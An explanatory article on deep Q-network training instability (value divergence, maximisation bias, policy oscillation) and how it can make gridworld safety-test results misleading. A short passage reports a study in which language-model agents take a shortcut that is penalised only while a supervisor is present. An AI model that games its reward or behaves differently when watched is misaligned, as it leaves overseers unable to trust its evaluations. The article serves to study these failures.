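# Training instability in deep Q-learning agents and what it does to safety evaluations

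## How a deep Q-network learns and what a safety test of one measures

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much reward each available action will bring. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by acting, receiving numerical rewards and adjusting. A group at DeepMind built the first DQN to play Atari 2600 video games from the screen image. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained it on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), then on 49 in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in 2015. With the same architecture and training settings for all 49 games, it beat human-level play on 29, by the count in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

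Safety researchers have since trained DQN-type agents in small test worlds and checked whether the agents behave as intended. DQN training has several weaknesses, and these affect the results of any such check.

### A world with four cells

A world of four cells arranged in a square is small enough to solve by hand. The agent starts in the top-left cell, A. A flower bed, F, is to the right of A, and a gravel path, P, is below A. The goal, G, is in the remaining corner, two moves away by either route. The *state* is the cell the agent occupies, and every state has four *actions*: left, right, up and down. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. Each move earns a reward of −1, or −2 if it steps onto the gravel. Reaching G adds 50 to the reward for that move and ends the *episode*, which is one attempt at the task and lasts at most 100 moves. Apart from the flowers and the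 gravel, the rules come from the suite of safety tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017).

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, the route over the flowers returns −1 + 0.99 × 49 = 47.51 and the route over the gravel returns −2 + 0.99 × 49 = 46.51. A *Q-value* is the agent's estimate of such a return, meaning the discounted future reward from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. The *greedy policy* takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state, so an agent with perfect estimates would walk over the flowers. The *action gap* in A, the difference in true value between the best action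 and the second best, is only 1 on values of about 47.

### Learning with a table

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, and corrects an entry each time the agent tries that pair. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

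The step size α sets how far the entry moves. The *target*, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, using the table's current estimates. If s′ ends the episode, the target is r alone. Otherwise the target itself contains an estimate, and researchers call this *bootstrapping*.

Every entry starts at 0, and α is 0.5. In the first episode the agent happens to walk over the flowers. Its first move earns −1 and leads to a cell whose entries are all 0, so Q(A, right) drops to −0.5. Its second move earns 49 and ends the episode, so Q(F, down) rises to 24.5. In the next episode the agent goes right from A again. The target is now −1 + 0.99 × 24.5 = 23.26, which is 23.76 above the current entry, and adding half of that difference raises Q(A, right) to 11.38. The reward for reaching the goal now affects the entry for the previous cell, and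 further episodes will bring that entry to its true value of 47.51.

Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, prove that the table converges to the true values with probability 1 under two conditions, for any world with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1. First, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Second, the step sizes must shrink slowly enough that they sum to infinity over the visits to each state-action pair, but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. Taking α = 1/n on the nth visit meets the second condition. The first condition matters even in a table with four cells. If Q(A, right) is wrongly low and the agent always acts greedily, it can walk the gravel forever and never collect the experience that would correct the entry.

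The proof that tabular Q-learning converges uses an artificial world built from the agent's log. Taking an action in a state of this world replays one of the agent's past tries of that action in that state, chosen with probabilities that depend on the step sizes. The world's exact optimal values equal the entries in the agent's table. As the log grows, the world's rewards and transition probabilities approach the real ones, so the table's entries approach the real optimal values. The proof requires each entry to be a running average over its own visits, which holds because updating one entry doesn't change the others. Two agents that learn from different random choices therefore end up with the same table and, except where actions tie, the same behaviour.

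### Replacing the table with a network

A table is unworkable for Atari because the input is a stack of four 84-by-84-pixel images, and the agent will rarely meet the same stack twice. Mnih and colleagues instead used a neural network that takes the stack as input and outputs one Q-value per action. All the estimates depend on the same weights, θ, so experience on one screen can improve the estimates for similar screens, but the method loses the property that the convergence proof relies on.

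Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here D is the *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions, and θ⁻ is the weights of the *target network*, a delayed copy of the Q-network used to compute the targets. As in the table, the target for a transition that ends the episode is just r. The gradient step treats the target as a constant and changes only the prediction Q(s, a; θ). This resembles supervised learning, except that the targets depend on the learner's own estimates and change as it learns.

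The training loop runs in this order:

1. The agent acts. With probability ε it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the greedy action. This is *epsilon-greedy exploration*. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of play and held it there for the remaining nine million.
2. The agent stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer. Once the buffer is full, new transitions overwrite the oldest. The 2013 agent kept the latest million frames.
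3. The training program draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer, 32 at a time in the 2013 work.
4. It computes a target for each transition from θ⁻ and takes one gradient step on θ.
5. After a fixed number of steps it copies θ into θ⁻, and the targets jump to their new values.

The 2013 algorithm had only the first four steps and computed its targets with the same network it was training. The target network first appeared in the 2015 paper.

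Mnih and colleagues wanted the buffer partly so that the network could learn from each transition many times. They also wanted it for stability. Consecutive frames of a game look much alike, so a network that trains on them in order gets long stretches of nearly identical data. The agent's current policy also determines what data arrive next. In the four-cell world, an agent that favours "right" gathers experience mostly from the flower bed. If one update makes it favour "down", the data switch to the gravel, and the estimates for the flower bed go uncorrected. Mnih and colleagues worried that such loops could trap the weights in a poor solution or make them diverge. Drawing at random from a long history mixes old behaviour with new and dampens the loop. Because older versions of the agent produced most of the buffer, this also requires *off-policy learning*, which means learning about one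 policy from data that another policy gathered. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, the company's own account of the 2015 agent, performance deteriorated severely when the team disabled replay.

The 2015 paper added the target network to counter a different feedback loop. When a gradient step raises Q(s, a), it tends to raise the estimates for similar states too, and s′ usually resembles s. Without a separate copy, the target would rise along with the prediction, so each update would shift the value the network was being trained to match. A delayed copy keeps the target fixed between refreshes, which slows the loop but does not remove it.

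Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of their 2013 experiments, even without a target network. The average of the highest Q-value over a fixed set of game states rose smoothly on all seven games. But on Breakout and Seaquest, the two games whose reward curves they printed, the average reward per episode fluctuated so much that the agent seemed not to be making steady progress. They attributed this to small weight changes, which can greatly change which states the agent visits. They took the smooth Q-value curves as a sign of stable training, which seems generous because an average of Q-values can rise smoothly while the choices based on them keep changing.

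The convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning does not carry over to DQN. Q-values can climb far above any possible return. In the four-cell world no return exceeds 49, so an estimate of 80 must be wrong. The greedy policy can keep switching between alternatives even while the Q-values stay within a sensible range. An agent can also lose a skill late in training, because updates for one situation change its estimates in another.

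### Runs, checkpoints and two kinds of score

A *seed* is the number that fixes the pseudo-random choices of a training run, such as the network's initial weights, the exploratory moves and the draws from the buffer. A *run* is one complete training of an agent from one seed. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the agent saved at one moment of a run. To test a checkpoint, an evaluator switches learning off and lets the agent play *evaluation episodes*.

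The evaluator can score those episodes by something other than the reward the agent trained on. Mnih and colleagues clipped positive rewards at 1 and negative rewards at −1 during training, then evaluated the agents on real game scores. Safety tests rely on this difference. Leike and colleagues gave each of their worlds a reward function, which the agent observes, and a *performance function*, which the agent does not observe and which captures what the designers actually want. A plainer name for the performance function is a *safety score*.

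In the four-cell world, the safety score is the total reward minus 10 for each step onto the flowers. Leike and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99 but did not discount rewards in the worlds themselves, and the last two columns here use the same convention.

| Route from A | True Q-value of the first move | Total reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, over the flowers | 47.51 | 48 | 38 |
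| Down, over the gravel | 46.51 | 47 | 47 |

The reward slightly favours the flowers, while the safety score clearly favours the gravel, so an agent that learns its task perfectly will fail the safety test. An agent will pass if it overestimates the value of "down" by a little more than 1, an error of about 2 per cent. The pass would be real for that checkpoint, but it would come from an estimation error that further training may correct, so it would not be evidence that the algorithm learns to avoid the flowers.

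Running more evaluation episodes would not expose the mistake. Neither this world nor a greedy policy has any randomness, so every episode from one checkpoint gives the same score. The average looks perfectly precise, but the evaluator has observed only one outcome of training. Atari results have a milder form of the problem. In the comparison that Google Research reproduces from the 2015 paper, the error bars show the spread over 30 evaluation episodes with different starting conditions. They show how much the score varies between episodes, but not how a second training run from another seed would have turned out.

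The score also depends on how the agent is evaluated. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues reported an average of 1,952 points on the game Q\*bert and a best single episode of 4,500. They kept ε at 0.05 during evaluation. At that setting, an agent whose greedy policy takes the gravel would still step onto the flowers by chance in roughly one episode in eighty, so safety scores from epsilon-greedy and greedy tests measure slightly different things.

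Researchers now apply the split between reward and safety score to language models too. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of the 2017 gridworlds, with task descriptions that never mention the hidden score. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a world in which taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward only while a supervisor is present but always lowers the hidden score. Over five seeds, agents in that world averaged an observed reward of 25.8 and a hidden score of 12.3.

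### DQN-type agents in 2025 and 2026

Those language models did not learn by Q-learning. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) notes that policy-gradient methods are the most common reinforcement-learning algorithms in the later stages of language-model training. These methods adjust the policy directly towards higher expected reward, without maximising over a table or network of Q-values. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one such method, as the dominant choice for alignment and attributes this to its stability, since PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy. PPO still trains a second network to estimate values. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) reports is becoming more popular, drops that network and compares each answer's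 reward with the average for a group of answers. A claim that language models share the failures caused by taking a maximum over bootstrapped Q-values therefore needs separate evidence.

DQN is still used for teaching and as a baseline. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its account of deep reinforcement learning on DQN and works through an example with drones. Researchers have modified DQN in many ways, and *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) calls Rainbow, the agent that combines these modifications, a standard reference for value-based methods. Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow in their gridworlds.

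Research on the underlying instabilities also continues, much of it on algorithms related to DQN. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) deals with networks that gradually lose the ability to learn, in methods that train several cooperating agents through a shared value estimate. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) looks for early warnings of runaway Q-values in soft actor-critic, which trains a separate policy alongside its Q-values and bootstraps those values much as DQN does.

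## Value divergence: estimates that grow too large

*Divergence* is the growth of Q-values without bound. No finite training run can show unbounded growth, so researchers look either for numbers that overflow the computer's range or for *soft divergence*, meaning Q-values larger than any return the environment allows, whether or not they later recover. Some authors use "divergence" for both unbounded growth and soft divergence. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) applies the word to any growth to unrealistically high values and calls this the most common failure of deep Q-learning.

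If no reward is larger than r in size, no return can be larger than r/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of that reward repeated forever. This limit is often far above any return the agent can get. In the four-cell world the largest reward is 49, so the limit is 4,900. That is a hundred times the largest real return, because the agent collects the reward only once per episode.

### Two states and one weight

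John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a two-state example of divergence in 1997. State 1 leads to state 2, the agent has no choices, and every reward is 0, so both states have a true value of 0. The estimates share a single weight θ and are θ for state 1 and 2θ for state 2, so both are correct only when θ = 0.

Suppose θ starts at 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, the step size α is 0.1, and the program trains only on the move from state 1 to state 2. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the prediction is 1. The update closes a tenth of the gap of 0.8, which raises θ to 1.08. But the estimate for state 2 has now risen to 2.16 and the target to 1.944, so the gap has widened to 0.864. In general,

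$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(2\gamma\theta - \theta) = \theta\,\big[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big]$$

Each update multiplies θ by 1.08, so 100 updates multiply it by about 2,200. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because the factor is above 1 whenever the discount factor γ is above ½.

Training on state 2 as well can stop this. If state 2 ends the episode, its target is 0 and its prediction is 2θ. The gradient of 2θ is 2, so this transition changes θ by −α × 2θ × 2 = −0.4θ. A batch that contains both transitions multiplies θ by 1 + 0.08 − 0.4 = 0.68, so the estimates shrink towards the right answer.

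Whether the estimates grow also depends on how often each state appears in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) discusses a version in which an agent visits state 2 several times for each visit to state 1. If state 2 always leads back to itself, its target is 1.8θ against a prediction of 2θ, and training on it reduces θ by only 4 per cent. A program that trains on both states equally therefore still multiplies θ by 1.04 per update. The estimates shrink only if state 2 appears in the data more than twice as often as state 1. An agent that learned from its own recent experience would easily meet that condition, but a program that draws its data in other proportions might not.

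A target network slows the growth. Between refreshes, the target stays at 1.8 times the old weight while the network trains towards it. If training closes the gap before each refresh, θ grows 1.8-fold per refresh, whereas without a target network it grows that much in about eight updates. In their Atari experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues refreshed the target network every 625 updates. At that rate, the 2,200-fold increase would take about 8,000 updates instead of 100, which is still a small fraction of the more than ten million updates in an Atari run of the usual length.

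The example combines three ingredients, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the *deadly triad* in their textbook:

- **Function approximation.** The two states share a weight. With a table, nothing would change the estimate for state 2, and the estimate for state 1 would settle at 0.9 times that number. It might be wrong, but it would be finite.
- **Bootstrapping.** The target contains an estimate. If the program trained on complete observed returns, the target would be 0.
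- **Off-policy learning.** The training data contain state 2 less often than the agent would visit it.

Leemon Baird had published another example in 1995, in which estimates diverge when the program updates all states equally often. DQN has all three ingredients, yet it learned dozens of Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues hint at the reason by adding one trainable number, u, to the two-state example, so that the estimates become θ(1 + u) and θ(2 + u). The estimates still grow at first, but then they fall and converge to 0. At least in this example, extra flexibility can turn unbounded divergence into a temporary overshoot.

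### How one update moves other estimates

For a network with many weights, Achiam and colleagues replace the single growth factor with a matrix. They put the Q-values of all state-action pairs into one vector, Q, and work out how an average gradient step changes it. For a small step,

$$Q_{\text{new}} \approx Q + \alpha\,K D\,(TQ - Q)$$

Here TQ is the vector of targets, averaged over possible next states. D is a diagonal matrix that holds ρᵢ, the share of the training data that comes from each pair i. K holds the effect of each pair on every other:

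$$K_{ij} = \nabla_\theta Q_i \cdot \nabla_\theta Q_j$$

If two pairs have similar gradients, their entry in K is large, and an update that raises one estimate raises the other too. The formula leaves out the target network and terms of the order of the squared step. It has one factor for each part of the triad: K for function approximation, D for the data and TQ for bootstrapping.

For a table, K is zero off the diagonal. In the two-state example, the gradients are 1 and 2, so an update to state 1 changes state 2's estimate by twice as much as state 1's. When state 1's estimate rises by 0.08, state 2's rises by 0.16, and after discounting, the target rises by 0.144. The target rises more than the prediction, so the prediction can never reach it.

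To find out when learning is stable, Achiam and colleagues ask when the update is a *contraction*. This means that it brings any two sets of Q-values closer together, by at least a fixed ratio, where the distance between them is their largest difference on any pair. Repeating a contraction leads to a single fixed point, which in this case is the true optimal values. With a constant K, two conditions are enough. For every pair i,

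$$\alpha K_{ii}\rho_i < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1+\gamma)\sum_{j\neq i}|K_{ij}|\,\rho_j < (1-\gamma)\,K_{ii}\,\rho_i$$

The first condition stops an estimate from jumping past its own target. The second limits the total influence of all other pairs. When the first holds, one update multiplies the largest difference by at most the greatest value, over all pairs i, of

$$1 - \alpha\Big[(1-\gamma)K_{ii}\rho_i - (1+\gamma)\sum_{j\neq i}|K_{ij}|\,\rho_j\Big]$$

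The bracket has to be positive for the differences to shrink. The paper prints the second condition with ≤, but a contraction needs the strict inequality, because equality would make this factor 1, which shows only that the differences do not grow.

The second condition is very hard to meet. With γ = 0.99, all the other pairs together must contribute less than 1/199 of a pair's own effect. The four-cell world has 12 state-action pairs outside the goal. If the data covered them equally, each of the other 11 would have to contribute less than 1/2,189 on average, so almost nothing learned in one cell would carry over to the next. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive. Networks that learn well in practice will usually violate it, so a violation does not predict divergence, and the analysis is more useful as a guide to what makes divergence more likely.

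They derive four causes of divergence from it. A step can be so large that the linear formula no longer describes it. A smaller step can fit the formula and still overshoot. The network can generalise too strongly between state-action pairs. The data can also lack some pairs, so that only generalisation changes their estimates. The last two causes reinforce each other. A network that generalises strongly raises the estimates for missing pairs, bootstrapping carries the increase to other states, and training on those states raises the estimates for the missing pairs again, with no observed reward to correct them.

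Achiam and colleagues also measured K in freshly initialised networks, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated walking tasks. Deeper networks had larger off-diagonal entries relative to the diagonal, and wider networks had larger diagonal entries. Networks built from rectified linear units, the type used in DQN, commonly ranked highest on both measures. Networks built from sine functions had much smaller off-diagonal entries.

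Their remedy, PreQN, uses an approximate inverse of K to cancel the influence that pairs in a training batch have on one another. It learned stably without a target network over seven seeds on five simulated control tasks, with scores comparable to those of two standard algorithms. With rectified linear units, it still diverged occasionally. Lowering the learning rate prevented this but reduced performance. Sine units also made the updates of a standard algorithm, TD3, follow their targets more closely, but its scores generally fell. The team had not retuned TD3 for sine units, so these scores may understate how well it can perform with them.

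Adding normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, is another way to change how the network responds to training. Achiam and colleagues point to CrossNorm, a 2019 method by Bhatt and colleagues that applies batch normalisation to a relative of DQN for continuous actions. It learns stably without a target network, which is encouraging, but the result is not for DQN on Atari.

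### Overestimation from taking a maximum

Q-values also grow for a statistical reason, which applies even when the agent stores them in a table. Suppose four actions are all worth 10 and the agent's estimates are 9, 10, 11 and 10. The estimates are right on average, but Q-learning uses the highest one, 11, in its target. When actions are equally good, taking the maximum selects the one whose value is most overestimated, which makes the target too high.

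Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, work out the size of this bias. If m actions have equal true values and their errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is 0.6 for four actions and 0.89 for the 18 actions of the full Atari controller. They also prove a result that doesn't need independent errors. If the errors sum to zero and their mean square is C, the maximum is too high by at least

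$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

Errors of 1, 1, 1 and −3 reach the limit exactly. Their mean square is 3, for which the formula gives 1, and the maximum is too high by 1. The cause of the errors makes no difference. In one demonstration, the team fitted polynomials to exact, noise-free values at a few points, and the maximum over ten fitted curves was still too high almost everywhere.

Bootstrapping then passes the bias back to earlier states. If all estimates rose equally, behaviour would not change. For example, an agent in the four-cell world that overestimated both first moves by 30 would still walk over the flowers. But real errors vary across states and actions, so even small ones can change which action has the highest estimate.

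Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced for tables in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates. For each update the program picks one set at random to train. That set chooses the best next action and the other set supplies its value:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big)$$

In the example with four equal actions, the first set would choose the third action because random error raised its estimate. The second set has its own error for that action, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so the bias disappears. When the true values differ, the method can underestimate instead.

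*Double DQN* uses DQN's existing target network instead of training a second network. The current network chooses the action and the delayed copy evaluates it. Van Hasselt and colleagues found in 2015 that ordinary DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games they tried. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where the overestimation was extreme, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. Double DQN learned much more steadily on both. Because both methods use a target network, the comparison isolates the change in how the target's action is chosen, which supports the team's conclusion that overestimation caused the drop in scores.

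Double DQN raised the median score across the 49 games from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 per cent is a human tester. By the scores in the paper's appendix, it did better than DQN on 30 games, worse on 18 and equally on one. The score rose from 70 to 180 per cent on Asterix but fell from 63 to 21 per cent on Centipede. On Pong, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns. These scores come from the best policy found during each run, so they would not fully show a late collapse.

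Double DQN reduces overestimation but doesn't remove it, because the delayed copy shares many of the current network's errors. Just after a refresh, the two networks are identical and the method is briefly ordinary Q-learning. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared Double DQN's estimates with the returns the agent later collected and found overestimation in 56 of 57 games. They then trained two Q-functions against each other, as the 2010 method does, with separate outputs on shared hidden layers. This reduced overestimation in 42 games, beat Double DQN on 47, and raised the aggregate score, an average over the middle half of the results, by 31 per cent.

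Greater separation between the two functions reduced overestimation further but did not improve scores. With two entirely separate networks, Nagarajan and colleagues often saw underestimation, and the gain over Double DQN fell to 23 per cent. Giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates again and substantially hurt performance on the 11 games they tested. The accuracy of an agent's average Q-value is therefore a poor guide to which agent plays best.

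### Soft divergence across 57 Atari games

The triad and the maximum bias both push Q-values up. Van Hasselt and colleagues designed their 2018 experiments to separate the two effects. They tested 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, with three runs of each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. They counted a run as soft-diverged if any Q-value exceeded this bound. Because realistic returns in these games are usually much smaller, the threshold misses many milder overestimates.

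Four versions of the target differed in which network chose the next action and which one evaluated it. The percentages combine results from all the other settings.

| Target | Network that chooses | Network that evaluates | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current | Current | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Delayed copy | Current | 33% |
| Target Q-learning, as in DQN | Delayed copy | Delayed copy | Lower than both above |
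| Double Q-learning, as in Double DQN | Current | Delayed copy | About 10% |

Inverse double Q-learning corrects some of the maximization bias but evaluates actions with the network it is training. Its divergence rate was 33 per cent, against 61 per cent for plain Q-learning, so reducing the bias helps even without delayed evaluation. The last two versions had even lower rates, so delayed evaluation helps as well.

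No run produced the overflow that would indicate unbounded growth. Estimates often rose past a million early in training and then fell back below 100, much as they did in the two-state example with the extra trainable number. But these runs lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length, so they provide little evidence about late training.

*Multi-step returns* had the clearest effect. Instead of one reward and an estimate, the target adds up n observed rewards and only then uses an estimate, which it multiplies by γⁿ:

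$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n \max_{a} Q(s_n, a)$$

With n-step returns, the target for state 1 becomes 2γⁿθ in the two-state example where state 2 leads back to itself. If γ = 0.9, this target falls below θ once n reaches 7, and θ then shrinks even if the program never trains on state 2. On Atari, increasing n from 1 to 10 reduced the share of plain Q-learning runs with soft divergence from 94 to 21 per cent. Longer returns are noisier, and after the first step they include rewards from actions that an older policy chose, so lengthening them indefinitely would distort what the agent learns.

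*Prioritised replay* draws transitions with large errors more often, which makes the training data more off-policy, or further from what the agent actually experiences. The strongest setting raised the rate of soft divergence from 52 to 77 per cent in plain Q-learning and from 2 to 23 per cent in double Q-learning, the most stable target in the study. Giving less weight to the frequently drawn transitions helped somewhat.

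Van Hasselt and colleagues found that 67 per cent of plain Q-learning runs with larger networks soft-diverged, compared with 53 per cent with small ones. They had expected larger networks to diverge less, because a very flexible network can store values almost separately, like a table. For double Q-learning, size made little difference. Achiam and colleagues measured larger diagonal entries in K for wider networks, which make the same learning rate move the estimates further. This may explain the plain Q-learning result, but it is a guess, since nobody measured K in the Atari runs.

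The larger networks nevertheless produced the best scores, partly because an agent's behaviour depends on the order of its Q-values, not their size. Some Q-learning agents had estimates around 1,000, ten times the possible maximum, and still played reasonably well, presumably because the best actions still had the highest estimates. A larger network can also represent finer differences between situations, and other settings can remove most of the added risk of divergence. The best typical score came from a large network with plain Q-learning targets, uniform replay and ten-step returns. Across all settings, though, soft divergence was associated with poor scores.

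### A loop after rewarded transitions

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that estimates can grow too large. A typical Q-network has shared layers that process the screen and a separate output for each action. Consecutive screens look alike, so training that raises the value of "left" on one screen also raises it on the next.

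Suppose the agent moves left, receives a reward of 1, and the game continues. Training raises Q(s, left), and Q(s′, left) rises with it. "Left" may now have the highest value in s′, in which case the next target contains that inflated value and pushes Q(s, left) up again. If the two estimates rise in step, the update behaves like

$$Q \leftarrow r + \gamma Q \qquad\text{with the limit}\qquad \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

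For r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 100, even if the agent never receives another reward and the true value is 1. Under the 2018 threshold, this agent would not count as soft-diverged, because its estimate approaches 100 without passing it.

The limit depends on how strongly the two states are linked. If Q(s′, left) is c times Q(s, left) and γc is below 1, the estimate settles at r/(1 − γc). With c = 0.9, that is only about 9. In the two-state example, c is 2 and γc is 1.8, so no limit exists. The bound therefore applies to neighbouring states whose estimates rise together. A network that raises the next state's estimate faster can still diverge.

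The direct evidence for the loop comes from one game, Alien. Chen and colleagues counted how often, in batches of 32 transitions, the best action in the next state was the one the agent had just taken. The count stayed high throughout training, but that alone does not establish the loop, because good play often requires the agent to keep moving in the same direction and the count included transitions without a reward.

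In a more direct test, the team forbade the target from reusing the same action after a positive reward. This clearly improved the score on Alien, but on Amidar, Bank Heist and Breakout it made little difference or was slightly worse than leaving the target alone. The rule also makes the target too low whenever repeating the action is best. The team suggests that the loop does more harm where rewards are frequent, as in Alien, and may even strengthen a weak signal where they are rare. This remains a hypothesis, because Alien is the only game with frequent rewards in the comparison.

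The full algorithm combines this rule with several networks, a cap on the targets based on discounted returns along greedy trajectories, and occasional resets of layers with extreme weights. On Atari-100K, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only 100,000 steps of play per game, Chen and colleagues report a median of 1.045 times the human score and a mean of 1.799. BBF, the strongest earlier method they list, has a lower median, 0.917, but a higher mean, 2.247. These results support the combination but don't show how much of the gain came from breaking the loop.

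### Discount factor and reward scale

A discount factor γ close to 1 makes each of these problems worse. The last column of the table is for a task that never ends, assuming that every maximum adds the same bias b. The total bias B is then γ(B + b), so B = γb/(1 − γ).

| γ | Largest possible return if rewards are at most 1 | Influence of other pairs allowed by the contraction condition | Total bias, as a multiple of b |
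|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3% | 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 999 |

In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) gradually raised DQN's discount factor, γ, during training. When γ rose past about 0.99, scores on Q\*bert and Seaquest dropped severely and the average value estimates became far too high. They also compared raising γ from about 0.95 to 0.99 over 20 million steps with keeping it fixed at 0.99, using five runs per game. Raising γ increased the average score on Q\*bert from 7,960 to 13,031, with smaller gains on Enduro and Beam Rider and no improvement on Breakout. On Seaquest the average rose from 4,072 to 6,095, but only because two runs scored above 11,000. The other three scored below every run with a fixed γ. By 50 million steps most of the advantage had gone, unless the learning rate was also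 lowered over time.

With a low discount factor γ, the agent gives little weight to distant rewards and may learn a different policy. Environments with long episodes are hard because the agent needs a high γ to give the outcome enough weight, and bias has many steps over which to accumulate. Short episodes are safer. In the four-cell world, for example, the goal is two moves away, and the target for the move that reaches it is an observed reward with no estimate in it. The loop that Chen and colleagues describe cannot start there either, because the only positive reward ends the episode.

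Large rewards make errors larger in absolute terms, but they do not make the triad unstable. Rewards do not appear in the contraction conditions, and the two-state example diverges with no rewards at all. Multiplying every reward by 50 raises the limit r/(1 − γ) from 100 to 5,000 and makes early prediction errors about 50 times as large. Under plain gradient descent, the steps grow by the same factor. A learning rate that suits rewards of 1 can then produce steps too large for the linear analysis to describe.

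Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards partly for this reason, and clipping also let them use one learning rate for every game. But clipping can change the task. In the four-cell world, it would change the gravel penalty from −2 to −1, the same as for flowers, and the goal reward from 49 to 1. Both routes would then return −1 + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01. The agent would have no reason to prefer either, and its safety score would depend entirely on small errors in its estimates. Dividing all the rewards by 49 would also keep them between −1 and 1 and would preserve the preference for the flowers, but it would shrink the action gap from 1 to about 0.02.

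## Policy oscillation: behaviour that never settles

In *policy oscillation*, the greedy policy keeps switching between alternatives during training while the Q-values stay bounded. An oscillating agent in the four-cell world might walk over the flowers at one checkpoint, the gravel at the next and the flowers again at the one after, however long it trained. In a special case called *chattering*, the weights converge to a single point but the greedy policy keeps switching. This can happen if two actions tie at that point, because even a tiny change in the weights can then reverse the choice.

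In both cases the behaviour changes because the weights change, so freezing the weights stops policy oscillation. *Action jitter*, in which the agent changes its action from one step of an episode to the next although the situation has hardly changed, can occur even with fixed weights. In 2021, Chen Chen, Hongyao Tang and colleagues proposed a remedy for jitter called policy inertia, which makes the agent less likely to switch actions between steps.

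### Greedy regions

Suppose an agent has a single weight, θ, and goes left when θ is above 0 and right otherwise. Its possible weights form two *greedy regions*, each a set of weights that produce the same greedy policy. The agent's greedy choices stay the same until θ crosses 0, when they reverse.

The policy also determines what data the agent gathers. Suppose the data from going left always push θ down, and the data from going right always push it up. The average direction of the update, or the *pull*, is then −1 above 0 and +1 at 0 or below. If θ starts at 0.3 and the step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it takes these values:

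0.3, −0.7, −0.2, 0.13, −0.12, 0.08, −0.08, 0.06, …

θ converges to 0 because the steps shrink, but it keeps crossing the border, so the agent never settles on left or right. With a constant step size of 0.1, θ would eventually alternate between two fixed values, such as 0.03 and −0.07. A DQN would behave more like this, since its learning rate usually does not shrink to zero.

The same can happen with many weights. Each greedy region produces its own data, so the updates in each region pull the weights toward their own target point. If that point lies inside the region, the policy can settle. Otherwise, the agent will change its policy and start gathering different data, which may pull the weights straight back.

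### Early evidence from linear methods

Researchers knew about this behaviour long before DQN. They mostly studied it with *linear* approximation, in which a Q-value is a weighted sum of *features*, fixed numbers that describe a state and an action. In 1996 Geoffrey Gordon described chattering in a linear version of *SARSA*, which resembles Q-learning but bootstraps from the action the agent takes next instead of from the best one. In 2000 he showed that the weights in linear SARSA approach a bounded region. This rules out divergence, but the policy could still switch forever while the weights stay in that region.

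Between those two results, Richard Sutton included the problem in a 1999 list of open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning. He noted that the weights of linear SARSA have no point at which the average update is zero, yet they do not diverge and "seem to chatter in the neighborhood of a good policy". He thought this outcome could be completely satisfactory in practice, but he wanted a theory that could describe it and guarantee something about its quality.

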